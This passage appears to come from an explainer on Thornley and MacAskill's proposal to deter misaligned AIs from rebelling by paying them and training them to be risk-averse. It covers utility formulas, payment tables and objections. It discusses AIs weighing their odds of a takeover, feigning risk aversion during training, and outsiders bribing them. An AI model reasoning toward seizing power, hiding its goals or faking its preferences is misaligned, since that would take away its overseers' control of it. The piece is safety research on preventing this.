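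If a failed attempt could end in shutdown, the AI would need to believe it had more than about a 51% chance of success before it rebelled, even if the conflict itself caused it no losses. An AI with a real chance of 20% would therefore cooperate if it was well calibrated, but rebel if it believed its chance was 60%.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose making cooperation more attractive to an AI that has ended up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. The developers would pay the AI for its work and let it spend the money as it liked, subject to safety checks. If it rebelled and failed, it would lose all future pay.

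This would be impossibly expensive if the AI valued every extra dollar equally. An AI that gave itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate, and probably wouldn't believe anyone who offered it. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In their main example, the value an AI places on having w dollars is:

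u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 is worth 0.63 to this AI, and the second $100 adds 0.23. No amount of money is worth more than 1, so the whole universe is worth only slightly more to it than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI starts with nothing, gives a takeover a chance t of succeeding, and gives the developers a chance q of paying the x dollars they promised. Failing and not getting paid are both worth 0, and a successful takeover is worth almost exactly 1. The AI cooperates if q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than t, so the payment must be more than:

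x = 100 × ln(q / (q − t))

In the paper's example, t is 50% and q is 51%, and the payment comes to about $394. This is the value today of all future pay, which is about 10 cents a day. The next figures apply the paper's formula to an AI that is 90% sure of getting paid, and are not in the paper itself.

| AI's estimate of its chance of taking over | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | $41 |
| 50% | $81 |
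| 80% | $220 |
| 89% | $450 |
| 90% or more | No sum is enough |

Suppose the AI's real chance of a successful rebellion is 30%, and the developers offer it $100 not to rebel. That is more than twice what a calibrated AI would need, but an AI that believed its chance was 80% would still rebel. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge how confident the AI is. An offer of $1,000 would be enough to prevent rebellion for almost any estimate below 90%.

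If the AI thinks a takeover has more than a 90% chance of success, only more trust that it will be paid can help deter it. If it were 99% sure of getting paid, $321 would be enough even at a 95% chance of success. Developers could earn that trust by publicly committing to pay and building a long record of doing so.

An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI in the example cooperates, but one ten times as risk-averse would steal the $10. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse than the one in the example would cooperate, but the payments in the table would be ten thousand times larger. At 50% confidence, it would need about $811,000, which might still be affordable if the AI did very valuable work.

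### Objections to the proposal

Payment can't deter an AI that knows it would almost certainly succeed in seizing power. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect less powerful AIs to come first. Those AIs might doubt their chances, partly because an apparent opportunity could be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals and to help make later AIs safe. However, this reply depends on less powerful AIs also being less confident, and the premature-attempt argument is about a less powerful AI that is still confident of success.

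A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that under the proposal only AIs too powerful to stop would still rebel, so people would lose the chance of being warned by a failed rebellion. The reply was that paying an AI to provide evidence of its bad goals would have a similar effect to a failed rebellion, without the damage. Thornley suggested that anyone with access to such an AI could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else.

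An outsider might offer the AI more money to work against its developers. But for an AI this risk-averse, a larger offer can't make up for a lower chance of being paid. If it is 51% sure its developers will pay it $394, it will turn down an outsider who offers it the whole universe but seems only 50% likely to deliver.

A risk-averse AI might also want control in order to prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would care almost as much about having some money to soften a disaster as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a takeover would prevent and payment would soften. If the AI rebels with a 50% chance of success, it has a 10% chance of facing the disaster with no help. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of being paid, that falls to 9.8%, so it cooperates. But if it overestimated its chance of taking over by two percentage points, it would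 rebel.

An AI with these preferences would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, and some people doubt that it would keep such odd preferences once it thought about them. The paper argues that the preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit them with a series of bets that leaves the AI worse off whatever happens. They also don't change as the AI gets richer, so it wouldn't become bolder as its savings grew.

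The most serious doubt is whether caution learned from small gambles would carry over to a real chance of taking over the world. Developers can't safely train an AI on one. They could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but the gap between those prizes and world takeover would still be huge. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. In the discussion, Thornley called these experiments small and said bigger ones were needed.

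An AI with bad goals might also pretend to be risk-averse during training. Risk aversion is simple, so the authors hope AIs can learn it before they are able to pretend. In one study they cite, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. A commenter worried instead that an AI might become too cautious to accept any deal, including one that would reveal its goals.

Another critic thought developers should concentrate on giving AIs good goals and treat risk aversion as a backup. Thornley agreed, and described risk aversion as a failsafe in case developers fail to give an AI good goals. It would be a weaker failsafe against an overconfident AI, because it changes how the AI weighs its chances of success but doesn't correct its estimate of them.
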